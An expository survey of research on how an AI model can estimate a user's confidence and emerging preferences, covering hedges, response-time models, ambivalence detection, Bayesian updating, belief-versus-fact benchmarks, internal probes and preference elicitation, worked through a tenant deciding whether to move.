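A typed message has no tone of voice, so an assistant has to rely more on wording. Hedges are the obvious words to look for, but people use them for many reasons besides doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research showing that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, and when the consequences are serious. Hedging also protects them from blame if they are wrong.

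Some hedges concern the choice of words, not the facts. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, describe an experiment in which two people had to refer to the same object several times. One of them first called it "a car, sort of silvery purple colored" and by the fifth round "the purple car". The speaker could see the car clearly from the start, and "sort of" marked a first attempt at describing it. "I think" isn't always a hedge, since it may just introduce an opinion in reply to "What do you think?"

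A rising tone in speech also doesn't always mean the speaker is unsure. In *Intonation as a Presentational Resource in Conversation*, Brennan (1992) treats conversation as joint work in which people keep exchanging evidence that they have understood each other. On this view, a tenant who says "It's the flat on Mill Road?" may only be checking that the assistant knows which flat she means.

Habit and native language also affect how people express doubt. If a user puts "I think" in most of her sentences, the assistant can learn very little from one more, though it might learn something when she leaves it out. Goupil and Aucouturier note that the words and grammar people use to mark certainty differ greatly between languages. A user writing in her second language may therefore carry over conventions from her first, or know "maybe" and "sure" but few words for the degrees of certainty between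 them. When she speaks, she may pause to find an English word for something she knows perfectly well. An assistant that compares her with the average native speaker could mistake all of this for doubt. Comparing her with her own earlier messages would be safer, though it takes time to collect enough of them.

Finding the hedges is the easier part. Paige and colleagues marked the hedges in 5,508 lines of speech from people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon, then tested how well language models could find them. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged words that are hedges with the share of hedges found, and is 1 for a perfect result. BERT, a small language model trained for the task, scored 0.91. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 0.71 with three worked examples in the prompt and 0.54 without them, when only 43% of the words it flagged were hedges. Newer models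 may well do better than this 2024 one.

Even a perfect score on that test would not mean the assistant could judge the user's confidence well, because the hedges included many uses of "like", "just" and "you know", which are weak evidence of whether the speaker believes her own story. Phrases such as "I think it was a mug" are more informative. Paige and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners rated such statements as less certain, and their ratings were related to how unsure the speakers had said they were. An assistant should therefore give more weight to an "I think" attached to a factual claim than to a sentence full of "like".

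### How long a choice takes

An assistant can also measure how long the user takes to choose. Psychologists often explain the link between decision time and preference with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold for one of them. Close choices take longer because the evidence favors neither option strongly.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the mathematics. Let *v* be how strongly a person prefers one option, and let *b* be how far the balance must move before she decides. The balance starts at zero, drifts toward the preferred option at an average rate of *v*, and also moves up and down at random. She ends up choosing the option she prefers with probability

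*1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))*.

The average position of the balance when she decides is *b* times the chance of choosing the preferred option minus *b* times the chance of choosing the other, which comes to *b tanh(bv)*. Since the balance drifts at rate *v*, her average decision time must be *b tanh(bv) / v*. In arbitrary units of time, this gives:

| Preference (*v*) | Threshold (*b*) | Chooses the preferred option | Average time |
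|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |

In the first three rows, a stronger preference makes the choice faster and more consistent. The last row describes a more cautious person, who has a clear preference but takes longer to choose than the hasty person in the first row, who hardly has one. An assistant that sees only the times would wrongly infer that the hasty person has the stronger preference.

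Researchers have begun to use response times in preference learning, where developers train language models on people's choices between two replies. The usual method uses only the choices, which can give the wrong result when people differ. Suppose that, with *b* = 1 for everyone, six out of ten people prefer reply A with a strength of 1 and the other four prefer reply B with a strength of 3. On average, A wins 53% of the choices, although the average preference favours B by 0.6. The difference in strength shows up in the response times, which average 0.33 units for B's supporters and 0.76 for A's.

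Echenique and colleagues correct for this by giving fast choices much more weight than slow ones, which hardly count. They prove that, with enough data, the weighted average approaches the true average preference, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. The method outperformed one that used choices alone, both on simulated data and on real choices between money sooner and money later. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds a similar diffusion model into the training of reward models, which predict how much people will like a reply. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response time as a sign of how strong a preference is. The standard datasets of people's choices don't include response times yet, but Echenique and colleagues argue that developers could record them with very little effort.

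These methods work best when they average over many people, because one person's distraction then matters little. An assistant estimating how sure the tenant is has data only from her. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) divides response time into the decision itself and a fixed "non-decision time" for taking in the question. A fixed value is reasonable when someone compares two short options and presses a key. In a chat, the gap before the tenant's next message also includes reading a long reply, typing on a phone and perhaps doing something else.

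People also have trouble interpreting each other's response times. Goupil and Aucouturier cite two studies in which observers could interpret them only if they had experience with the task themselves. An assistant could get closer to laboratory conditions by showing the tenant two buttons, such as "Stay until the lease ends" and "Leave early", and comparing her time with how long she usually takes over similar choices. The result would still be weak evidence, and if the choice matters, asking her would probably be quicker.

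### Recognising hesitancy and ambivalence

Recent systems combine many of these signals to detect hesitancy and ambivalence, mainly for programmes that help people change their behaviour. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026) describes hesitancy as reduced commitment that shows over time in pauses, hedges and slower speech. Ambivalence means having strong feelings for and against the same thing, as when the tenant loves the new flat but dreads the cost of leaving the old one.

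Ordinary measures of sentiment miss ambivalence because they subtract the negative from the positive. If the tenant's feelings about moving are 0.8 positive and 0.7 negative, her net score is 0.1. A neighbour who hardly cares, with 0.2 and 0.1, gets the same score. Martins and colleagues therefore include an index that psychologists use, which takes the average of the positive score *P* and the negative score *N* and subtracts the gap between them:

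*(P + N)/2 − |P − N|*.

The tenant scores 0.65 and her neighbour 0.05.

The system takes the sound and transcript of a video in which someone answers a question and divides them into overlapping five-second windows. For each window, it combines general measurements of the sound and text with 74 features chosen from research on doubt and ambivalence, such as the length of pauses, rising pitch, hedges and words like "but" and "although". It gives more weight to the most informative windows, because a person may talk fluently for a minute and hesitate for only a few seconds. Measuring pauses and pitch directly avoids relying on counts of "um", which can be wrong in automatic transcripts.

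On 525 test videos, a version that weighted every window equally had a macro-F1 of 0.701 (the average of the F1 scores for videos with and without hesitancy or ambivalence). Learning which windows mattered raised it only to 0.705. Adding the 74 features and averaging five copies of the model raised it to 0.722, but that comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The system came third in a 2026 recognition challenge with a score of 0.7455.

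Most other systems for this task also analyse faces, and some add posture or the surrounding scene. Martins and colleagues came third without any images, which suggests that an assistant could do much of this task with only a microphone. Users would then not need a camera, though laws on emotion recognition may still restrict where the assistant can listen for such signals.

A system that scores in the low 0.70s still makes many errors, and the training labels record only whether hesitancy or ambivalence occurs somewhere in a video. Such a system might detect that the tenant sounds torn, but it would have to ask her what she is torn about.

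## Estimating a user's confidence over a conversation

One pause or one "I think" is weak evidence of how sure the tenant is, but over a conversation an assistant sees many such signals and sometimes gets a direct answer. To combine them, it has to keep a running estimate and work out how much each new message should change it.

### What the assistant can store

The simplest estimate is a probability for each claim, such as "The tenant is 70% sure that her notice period is 60 days." That figure is itself a guess. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a study of how people interpret sentences about what others believe, notes that a fuller model would have to represent our uncertainty about other people's uncertainty. An assistant could do this by assigning probabilities to several levels of confidence. It might give a 20% chance that the tenant is 50% sure,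 a 50% chance that she is 70% sure and a 30% chance that she is 90% sure. The average is 72%, and the assistant can use the spread to judge how much it could learn by asking her.

Booking systems usually keep a dialogue state, which lists the details a task needs, such as an area, a price range or a date, and the value the user has given for each. Many attach a probability to each value because the system may have misheard the user. The user's own confidence needs to be stored separately, because a system can assign a 95% probability to a tenant having said "60 days" while she is only 70% sure that 60 is right.

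Tutoring software often uses knowledge tracing, which estimates whether a student has learned a skill. Suppose the software gives a student a 40% chance of knowing how to read a notice clause. Students with the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and those without it guess correctly 20% of the time. After one correct answer, the chance that this student has the skill is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. The software then allows for learning from the exercise. If 15% of students who lack the skill learn it each time, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or 79%. Because this method tracks skill, it treats a correct answer the same whether the student was sure or doubtful. The step that allows for learning is still useful for tracking confidence, because a person's confidence can also change during a conversation.

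A chat assistant can also write itself a memory note, such as "User is unsure about her notice period." Unlike a number, a note can include the reason for her doubt. But an assistant that reads this note a week later can't tell whether she hedged once or ten times, or how much a confident message should change it. A dated note of her words, such as "On Tuesday she wrote that she thinks it's 60 days," is more useful because the assistant can reinterpret it later.

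Finally, the estimate may exist only as a pattern in a language model's internal activity. The pattern can affect the reply, but nobody can read or correct it without special tools. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) instead built a model with an explicit list of beliefs that researchers can edit. The model covers only simulated pedestrians' beliefs about which of 24 places are open.

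### Updating on a hedge

Suppose an assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that the tenant is unsure of her notice period. Suppose also that users hedge in 60% of the messages they write when unsure and in 20% of those they write when sure. The tenant writes "I think it's 60 days." Out of 1,000 users like her, 300 are unsure and 180 of those hedge, while 700 are sure and 140 of those hedge. The assistant now knows that she is one of the 320 who hedge, and 180 of them are unsure. In the form of Bayes' rule,

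*P(unsure | hedge) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56*.

For longer conversations, it is quicker to work with odds, the probability that the user is unsure divided by the probability that she is sure. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A hedge is three times as common among unsure users as among sure ones (60% against 20%), so each hedge multiplies the odds by three. One hedge raises the odds to 1.29, a probability of 0.56. If the two hedges are independent, a second raises the odds to 3.86, a probability of 0.79.

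Messages without a hedge are also evidence. They make up 40% of unsure users' messages and 80% of sure users', so each one halves the odds that the user is unsure. If the tenant's first message had been a plain "It's 60 days", the estimate would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.18. An assistant that updates only on hedges will therefore drift toward rating every user as unsure.

### Users who hedge out of habit

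The second multiplication is correct only if one hedge doesn't make another more likely among users who are equally sure. Habit breaks this assumption. Suppose one user in five hedges in 80% of messages, whether sure or not. To keep the overall rates at 60% and 20%, the other four must hedge in 55% of their messages when unsure and 5% when sure. The chance that a sure user hedges twice running is then

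*0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13*,

which is more than three times the 0.04 that independence implies. For unsure users the chance hardly changes (0.37 instead of 0.36).

| Hedges in a row | P(unsure), if hedges are independent | P(unsure), if one user in five hedges out of habit | P(habitual hedger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
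| 3 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The first hedge raises the estimate as before, but the second adds nothing and the third lowers it, because the more often someone hedges, the more likely it is to be a habit. An assistant that treated the hedges as independent would be 92% sure that the tenant was in doubt when the evidence supported only 50%. Counting each hedge in a single sentence separately causes a similar error. "I think it's maybe 60 days, but I'm not certain" expresses one doubt three times, so the assistant should count it once.

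Learning the tenant's own rates is better still. Suppose she hedges in 90% of her messages when unsure and 70% when sure. A hedge then raises the estimated probability that she is unsure only from 0.3 to 0.36, while a message without one lowers it to about 0.13, so the assistant learns more when she doesn't hedge. To find these rates, however, the assistant has to know how sure she was in some of her earlier messages, so it has to ask her now and then.

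### Letting an estimate fade

The calculations so far treat the tenant's confidence as fixed, but she may phone a friend or reread the lease between messages. Knowledge tracing handles this with its learning step, and an assistant can do the same. Suppose that between one message and the next, 14% of unsure users become sure and 6% of sure users become unsure. If *p* is the probability that she was unsure before, the probability now is

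*0.86p + 0.06(1 − p) = 0.06 + 0.8p*.

Each message unrelated to the notice period therefore moves the estimate a fifth of the way back toward 0.3. The estimate falls from 0.79 to 0.70 after one such message, 0.55 after three and 0.35 after ten. If the tenant reads the clause and never mentions it, this fading at least limits how long the assistant keeps explaining notice periods to her.

How quickly the assistant should change its estimate depends on the subject. The user's confidence about the lease will probably stay the same until she learns something new, but her wish to move may change after a bad night with the neighbours. Some events also call for an immediate revision. If she writes "Found the clause, it's definitely 60", the assistant should discard the estimate it built from her earlier hedges, because she is no longer in doubt.

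An assistant can revise its estimate more easily if it also keeps the evidence. Suppose it stores only "0.79 unsure" and learns a week later that the tenant hedges in nearly every message. It can't tell how much of the 0.79 came from her hedges and how much from her saying outright that she didn't know. If it had kept her words, it could recalculate the estimate.

### Competing explanations for the same behaviour

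How sure a user is may not fully explain what they do. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes that systems keep several explicit explanations of a user's behaviour, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and revise them as evidence arrives. The scores measure the system's confidence in its explanations, not the user's confidence. In the paper's example, a robot helps an elderly person with medication. During a routine check, the person hesitates slightly and doesn't mention the medicine. They may believe they have already taken it, they may be uncertain or have forgotten, or they may be avoiding the subject. A system that looked only for doubt would miss the first possibility, in which the person is sure and perhaps wrong. The robot asks tentatively whether they have taken the medicine today and uses the answer to revise all three scores.

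The tenant's case is similar if she ignores a question about when she plans to leave. She may be undecided, or she may not want her letting agent's chatbot to know, in which case more help with deciding would annoy her.

Gena's design divides the record between several kinds of memory. Working memory holds what the user seems to believe or feel at the moment, while episodic memory stores past interactions and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Gena warns that such a system may read too much into behaviour or be too confident in its conclusions, and recommends cautious updating. Gena does not specify how to calculate the updates and has not yet tested the design. A working version would need figures like the 60% and 20% above for each explanation, which are much harder to get for "avoiding the subject" than for a hedge.

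### How well language models estimate other people's certainty

A developer could skip these calculations and have a language model read the conversation and estimate how certain the user is. Sicilia and Alikhani made an early attempt to measure how well this works, using three collections of conversations. In CaSiNo, pairs of people negotiate over supplies for a camping trip and then rate their satisfaction with the deal on a five-point scale. In CANDOR, strangers get to know each other over video, and then each privately rates on a seven-point scale how much they liked the other and how much they think the other liked them. In MultiWOZ, one person plays a booking assistant and another plays a customer. Its satisfaction ratings came from crowdworkers who read the conversations, not from the customers.

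Sicilia and Alikhani turned these ratings into probabilities to represent how certain a person was of being, for example, "more satisfied than would occur by chance". Each probability is the share of all ratings in the collection that were lower than that person's, so a rating of 4 that is higher than 70% of the ratings becomes 0.7.

The first task was to estimate a person's certainty about their own feelings. The second was to estimate their certainty about someone else's feelings, such as how sure speaker A is that speaker B likes them. The third was to estimate false uncertainty, which here is A's probability that B likes them minus the probability implied by B's own rating. If A's probability is 0.7 and B's rating implies 0.4, A's false uncertainty is +0.3.

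Seven chat models made direct estimates: two versions of Llama 3, two of Mixtral, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers also used an eighth model, M2-BERT, to convert conversations into numbers, and trained separate predictors on those numbers. They scored the estimates by the share of variance explained, which is 100% for perfect estimates, 0% for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

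On the first task, the chat models' raw estimates were far worse than always guessing the average. They missed by 45 percentage points on average. Sicilia and Alikhani then fitted a straight-line correction on 100 conversations, which roughly halved the error to 22 points, but the models still explained only 1.5% of the variance on average. The results improved somewhat when each of the four smaller models made ten estimates and the researchers averaged them:

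| Collection | Feeling in question | Variance explained, average of seven models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR | Liking the other person | 0.5% | 2.3% (Mixtral 8x7B) |
| CaSiNo | Satisfaction with the deal | 2.0% | 3.9% (Mixtral 8x22B) |
| MultiWOZ | Satisfaction with the booking assistant | 4.2% | 6.8% (GPT-4o) |

The best of these figures corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.26. When the correction used about 800 conversations instead of 100, the best result reached 12.5%, but the average was still 2.1%. Giving the models each speaker's age, sex, race and education tended to improve the larger models' results and worsen those of the smaller ones.

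People were not much better. In CANDOR, the other speaker's guesses explained 2.7% of the variance after the same kind of correction. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that people may have individual baselines for expressing how strongly they believe something. If so, a habitual hedger would be as hard for a human listener to read as for an assistant. People also have reasons to hide what they feel when they are negotiating or being polite to strangers.

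No chat model's direct estimates explained any of the variance in false uncertainty, and the best trained predictor explained 0.3% on average. The task is hard partly because the model has to estimate two probabilities and subtract one from the other. If each estimate has a typical error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. That is nearly as large as the overconfidence in the example above. An assistant that has the tenant's lease has an easier task because it only needs to estimate her confidence.

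These results are only indirect evidence about a user's confidence in a factual claim, because the ratings measure the strength of a feeling. A negotiator who has no doubt that he got a bad deal will still end up with a low "certainty" of being satisfied, because he gives the deal a low rating. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

One smaller experiment suggests that asking for a degree of certainty can improve accuracy. Two Llama models judged whether both negotiators in a conversation were satisfied. Asking for a certainty on a ten-point scale, instead of a yes or no, raised the smaller model's accuracy from 60.5% to 65.5% and the larger model's from 68.5% to 70.5%.

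### Training assistants on simulated users

Developers can't easily train a model to notice unspoken doubt, because ordinary chat records don't show what users were thinking. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by simulating users whose thoughts are recorded. Each user has a background and a hidden state that changes during the conversation. One part of the state covers slow-changing traits, such as the user's values and circumstances. Another covers short-lived ones, such as mood, current concerns and passing judgements. A third tracks unresolved goals and how far the user has come to trust the assistant.

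At every turn, the simulator updates the hidden state and uses it to write the user's message. An "Oracle" assistant, which has access to the state, then writes a reply. The researchers train an ordinary model, the student, on the Oracle's replies but give it only the conversation. Suppose a simulated tenant asks about notice periods and her hidden state includes doubt about moving. The Oracle might answer the question and then ask whether she has decided to leave. After many such examples, the student may learn to ask the same thing when a conversation contains similar hints.

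Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen, Llama and OLMo. The models improved by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points on one benchmark of writing replies that respect users' preferences. Results were mixed on tests of working out what a character in a story believes. Qwen gained 13 points on one such test, while OLMo improved on one set of stories but got worse on both tasks in another.

None of these tests measured whether a model could tell how sure a user was, and the student never produces an estimate that someone could check. Wang and colleagues also describe the hidden states as settings of the simulator, not measurements of real minds. If simulated users write "maybe" whenever their hidden state is set to unsure, the student will learn a much more consistent link between that word and doubt than real messages contain. A simulator for this purpose would need to include users who hedge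 out of habit and users who hide their doubts.

### Keeping the user's belief apart from the facts

To track what a user believes, a model has to separate the user's beliefs from what it treats as true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even if X is false. On false beliefs, the 15 models tested averaged 54.4% accuracy when users asked about their own belief and 80.7% when the question was about someone else's. A later version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models and found the same weakness in all of them. When the user's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%,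 and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten open-weight models and 18 ways of stating a belief. The gap in accuracy between true and false claims depended heavily on the wording. Accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I believe", 49 points lower after "I am certain" and 50 points lower after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt".

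Six of the wordings stated a confidence level, from "I am 0% confident" to "I am 100% confident". The five largest models confirmed at least 73% of these statements at every level up to 80%, whether the claim was true or false. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims hardly changed. Among these six wordings, the models did worst when the user was sure and wrong, which is when an assistant most needs to notice the user's confidence.

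Nguyen and Salim traced the failure to fact-checking. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of the answers mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This could have been a coincidence of which questions prompted fact-checking, so the researchers also told the models either to check the facts or not to. The figures below are average accuracies on false claims:

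| Wording | No instruction | Told to fact-check | Told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

So the models could mostly do the task, but they tended to answer a different question. An assistant can fix this by handling the two questions separately. It can first record that the tenant is certain of 60 days, with an instruction not to judge the claim, and then check the lease. Nguyen and Salim warn that the same instruction could stop a model from correcting misinformation, so it shouldn't apply to the reply.

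A high score on this task would be weak evidence that a model can track a user's confidence. The correct answer is always yes, so a program that agreed with everything would get full marks. The "80% confident" question only requires a model to repeat what the user has just said. The researchers used single messages and didn't test the leading commercial models.

Turning another person's "probably" into a number is a harder test. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* that seven of ten models did this in much the same way as people, apart from the bias toward their own beliefs mentioned earlier. An assistant's estimate of the tenant's confidence may therefore partly reflect whether the assistant thinks she is right.

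### Looking for the estimate inside a model

If a language model estimates how sure its user is, researchers might be able to read that estimate from the model's internal activity. The usual tool is a linear probe, which predicts something about the user from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to read 13 attributes in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attributes included gender, income, trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user wanted the truth or only confirmation, but not the user's confidence in a claim.

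Holmov and colleagues trained their probes on what the models assumed about users. After a conversation, they gave the model multiple-choice questions, such as which intent the user most likely had, and used its answers as the labels. A high-scoring probe therefore predicts the model's assumption accurately, but the assumption may be wrong. A confidence probe built this way would measure perceived confidence, meaning how sure the user seems to the model.

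A probe's accuracy also depends on its training examples. One common method adds an explicit cue to each prompt, such as a statement of the user's gender. Probes trained this way had F1 scores of about 0.98 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on the models' assumptions in natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. Similarly, a confidence probe trained on messages that begin "I'm really not sure" might learn to detect that phrase and miss a tenant whose doubt shows only in her questions.

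Holmov and colleagues cite a 2024 project that built a dashboard where chatbot users could see and change the model's assumptions about them. Its probes read demographic attributes such as age and gender. If a probe could also read how sure the model assumes a user is, a similar display could let the tenant see "Seems unsure about moving" and correct it. But corrections might have side effects. When Holmov and colleagues altered one attribute inside a Llama model, its answers about that attribute changed 78% of the time, but its answers about the other twelve also changed 37% of the time.

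Researchers can also ask the model what it assumes about the user, instead of using a probe. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models score users from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions and explain the scores. One user asked which US First Lady had a spaniel called Millie, and said they thought it was Laura Bush but were "really not sure". A Llama model gave this user 1.0 for seeking information and 0.2 for seeking validation, and its explanations mentioned the user's uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues then trained probes on the nine dimensions, which include whether the user is right but not how sure the user is.

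*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) comes closer to a running estimate. It examines language models trained to imitate an assistant that learns a user's flight preferences by Bayesian updating. Probes of the models found a prior, a likelihood and a posterior consistent with the assistant's. These probabilities represent the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants. The tenant's own uncertainty would need a separate estimate. The researchers note that probes alone can't show whether a model uses the detected belief, so they tested this by changing the belief directly.

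None of these studies shows that a probe can measure how sure a user is of a claim. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to ask users how confident they are during ordinary conversations and compare their answers with the probe's estimates. They would need many users who are sure but wrong, or unsure but right, because otherwise a probe could score well by detecting whether the claim was true. They would also need several messages from each user, to check that the probe wasn't just detecting people who hedge a lot.

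## Helping users who do not yet know what they want

An assistant can help the tenant decide whether she wants to move by asking her questions, showing her flats or explaining what she would be giving up. Which of these helps depends on whether she already has a preference she hasn't mentioned or has yet to form one.

### Choosing a question by its expected benefit

The standard method, Bayesian preference elicitation, assumes that the user already has a preference that the assistant doesn't know. The assistant assigns a probability to each thing the user might care about and works out how good each option would be in each case. It then asks a question if the answer is likely enough to improve its recommendation.

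Suppose the tenant's present flat is cheap and the one she is considering is comfortable. The assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she cares most about price and a 0.4 probability that she cares most about comfort. It rates her options like this:

| | She cares most about price (0.6) | She cares most about comfort (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay | 10 | 3 | 7.2 |
| B: move | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |

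If the assistant doesn't ask, its best recommendation is to stay, which has an expected value of 7.2. If it asks the user what matters most to her and she answers reliably, it can recommend the better option whichever answer she gives. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, so asking adds 2.4 to the expected value.

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives the general definitions. Let *b* be the assistant's current probabilities and *V(b)* the expected value of the best option under them. An answer *r* to a question *q* would change the probabilities to *bᵣ*. The posterior expected utility of the question averages the value of the best option over the possible answers:

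*PEU(q) = Σ p(r | q) V(bᵣ)*.

The expected value of information is *PEU(q) − V(b)*, which is 9.6 − 7.2 = 2.4 in the example. The assistant asks the question with the highest value and can stop when no question is worth the trouble of answering. This rule is "myopic", meaning that the assistant plans only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useless by itself but would lead to a good one.

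*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses a different rule: it chooses the question that should reveal the most about the user's preferences. That isn't always the most useful question. If the tenant is equally likely to prefer gas or electric cooking, asking her which she prefers resolves one bit of uncertainty, slightly more than asking about price and comfort (0.97 bits). But if both flats have electric cookers, her answer can't change the recommendation.

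### When the user is unsure of her own answer

A tenant who has hardly thought about moving may name the wrong priority. Suppose such answers are right 75% of the time. Of 100 tenants like her, 60 care most about price, and 45 of them say so while 15 say comfort. Of the 40 who care most about comfort, 30 say comfort and 10 say price. The assistant recommends staying to the 55 who say price, and moving to the 45 who say comfort. The average value is

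*(45 × 10 + 10 × 3 + 15 × 4 + 30 × 9) / 100 = 8.1*.

The question is now worth 0.9 points instead of 2.4. If the effort of answering is equivalent to losing one point, the assistant should ask a tenant who already knows what she wants, but not this one.

If her answer is right with probability *r*, following it yields *3.6 + 6r*. At 60% this is 7.2, the same as not asking. At 50% it is 6.6, so an assistant that treats a guess as a settled preference does worse than one that never asked. Asking how sure she is would help the assistant avoid this mistake.

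She may also say "I don't know". If half of all tenants say this regardless of what they care about, and the other half answer reliably, the question is worth half of 2.4, or 1.2.

These calculations still assume that she has one real priority, which she sometimes misreports or can't name. But she may care about both, with 60% of the weight on price and 40% on comfort. Staying is then worth 7.2 to her and moving 6.0, and there is nothing more to find out. If the assistant asks which matters more, she will truthfully say price, and it will wrongly conclude that staying is worth 10 to her and moving only 4. It will still recommend staying, but it will present a close decision as an easy one.

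Or she may have had no view on price and comfort until the assistant asked, in which case her answer had no existing view to match.

### Do people have preferences to report?

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences in the course of answering questions about them. He likens these preferences to the calls of a baseball umpire who is quoted as saying of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," in contrast to one umpire who calls them as he sees them and another who calls them as they are.

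His main evidence is that people's preferences can reverse when the question changes. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like these:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the big-prize bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did this.

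Slovic argues that reversals happen because naming a price draws attention to amounts of money. In support of this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners. They also occurred when no risk was involved. In one experiment, people chose 1,600 dollars in a year and a half over 2,500 dollars in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the 2,500 dollars 75% of the time. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, tested 13 possible objections to it and still found reversals. Later researchers did eliminate them, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a tenant choosing a flat has.

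An assistant could get conflicting answers by asking a user "Would you rather stay or move?" and "How much more rent would you pay for the new flat?" The second question may increase how much the user cares about price, which is what the assistant was trying to measure.

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work it out from more basic values. The tenant may know that she values quiet and seeing her friends without knowing whether she would want a flat across town. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) adds that people can process only so much information, so how they construct a preference depends on the task.

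In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson accepts that the construction of preferences matters but thinks researchers have read too much into the evidence. In his view, much of it shows only that people find absolute values and trade-offs hard to judge, so they rely on comparisons. The tenant may not know whether 40 minutes is a long commute until she sees a flat 20 minutes away. Simonson argues that people also have more stable, "inherent" preferences, which have more influence when they experience the thing itself. *The Synthesis of Preference* agrees that research on construction may have gone too far, and it treats inherent preferences as dispositions. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences and that the meaning of "inherent" is unclear.

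Both sides give an assistant reasons to show the tenant real alternatives, and perhaps to suggest a visit, before asking what she prefers. They disagree more about why this works, and so about how far to trust her answer afterwards. Her answer should last if the visit brought out a disposition she already had, but it may not if she constructed the preference on the spot. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) studied how stable such preferences are. Since the tenant can't easily withdraw her notice once she sends it, an assistant would do well to ask her again on another day first.

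### Matching the help to what the user lacks

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) turned the idea that people construct their preferences into a model of users called COPREF, short for "co-constructed preferences". They criticise developers for assuming that users are experts who can state any preference when asked. A new hiker shopping for boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, so asking her which depth she wants is no use.

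In COPREF, each user has a target item, such as a particular pair of boots, and her preferred value for every feature is the one the target has. At first she is aware of only a few of these preferences. Her preference state, *Sₜ*, is the set of features on which she has formed a preference by turn *t*. For an expert user this set is complete from the start. For a COPREF user it grows only when the assistant mentions a feature in a way that suits its type:

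| Type of feature | What the user needs | Example | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Only to be asked | Price | Ask, show examples or explain |
| Experience | To see real options | Whether a film is a slow burn | Show examples |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain |

The types come from economics, where they describe what a buyer needs to judge a product. For the tenant, the rent might be a search feature and the feel of the neighbourhood an experience feature. A break clause, which lets a tenant end the lease early, might be a credence feature, because she can't say whether she wants one until she knows what it does.

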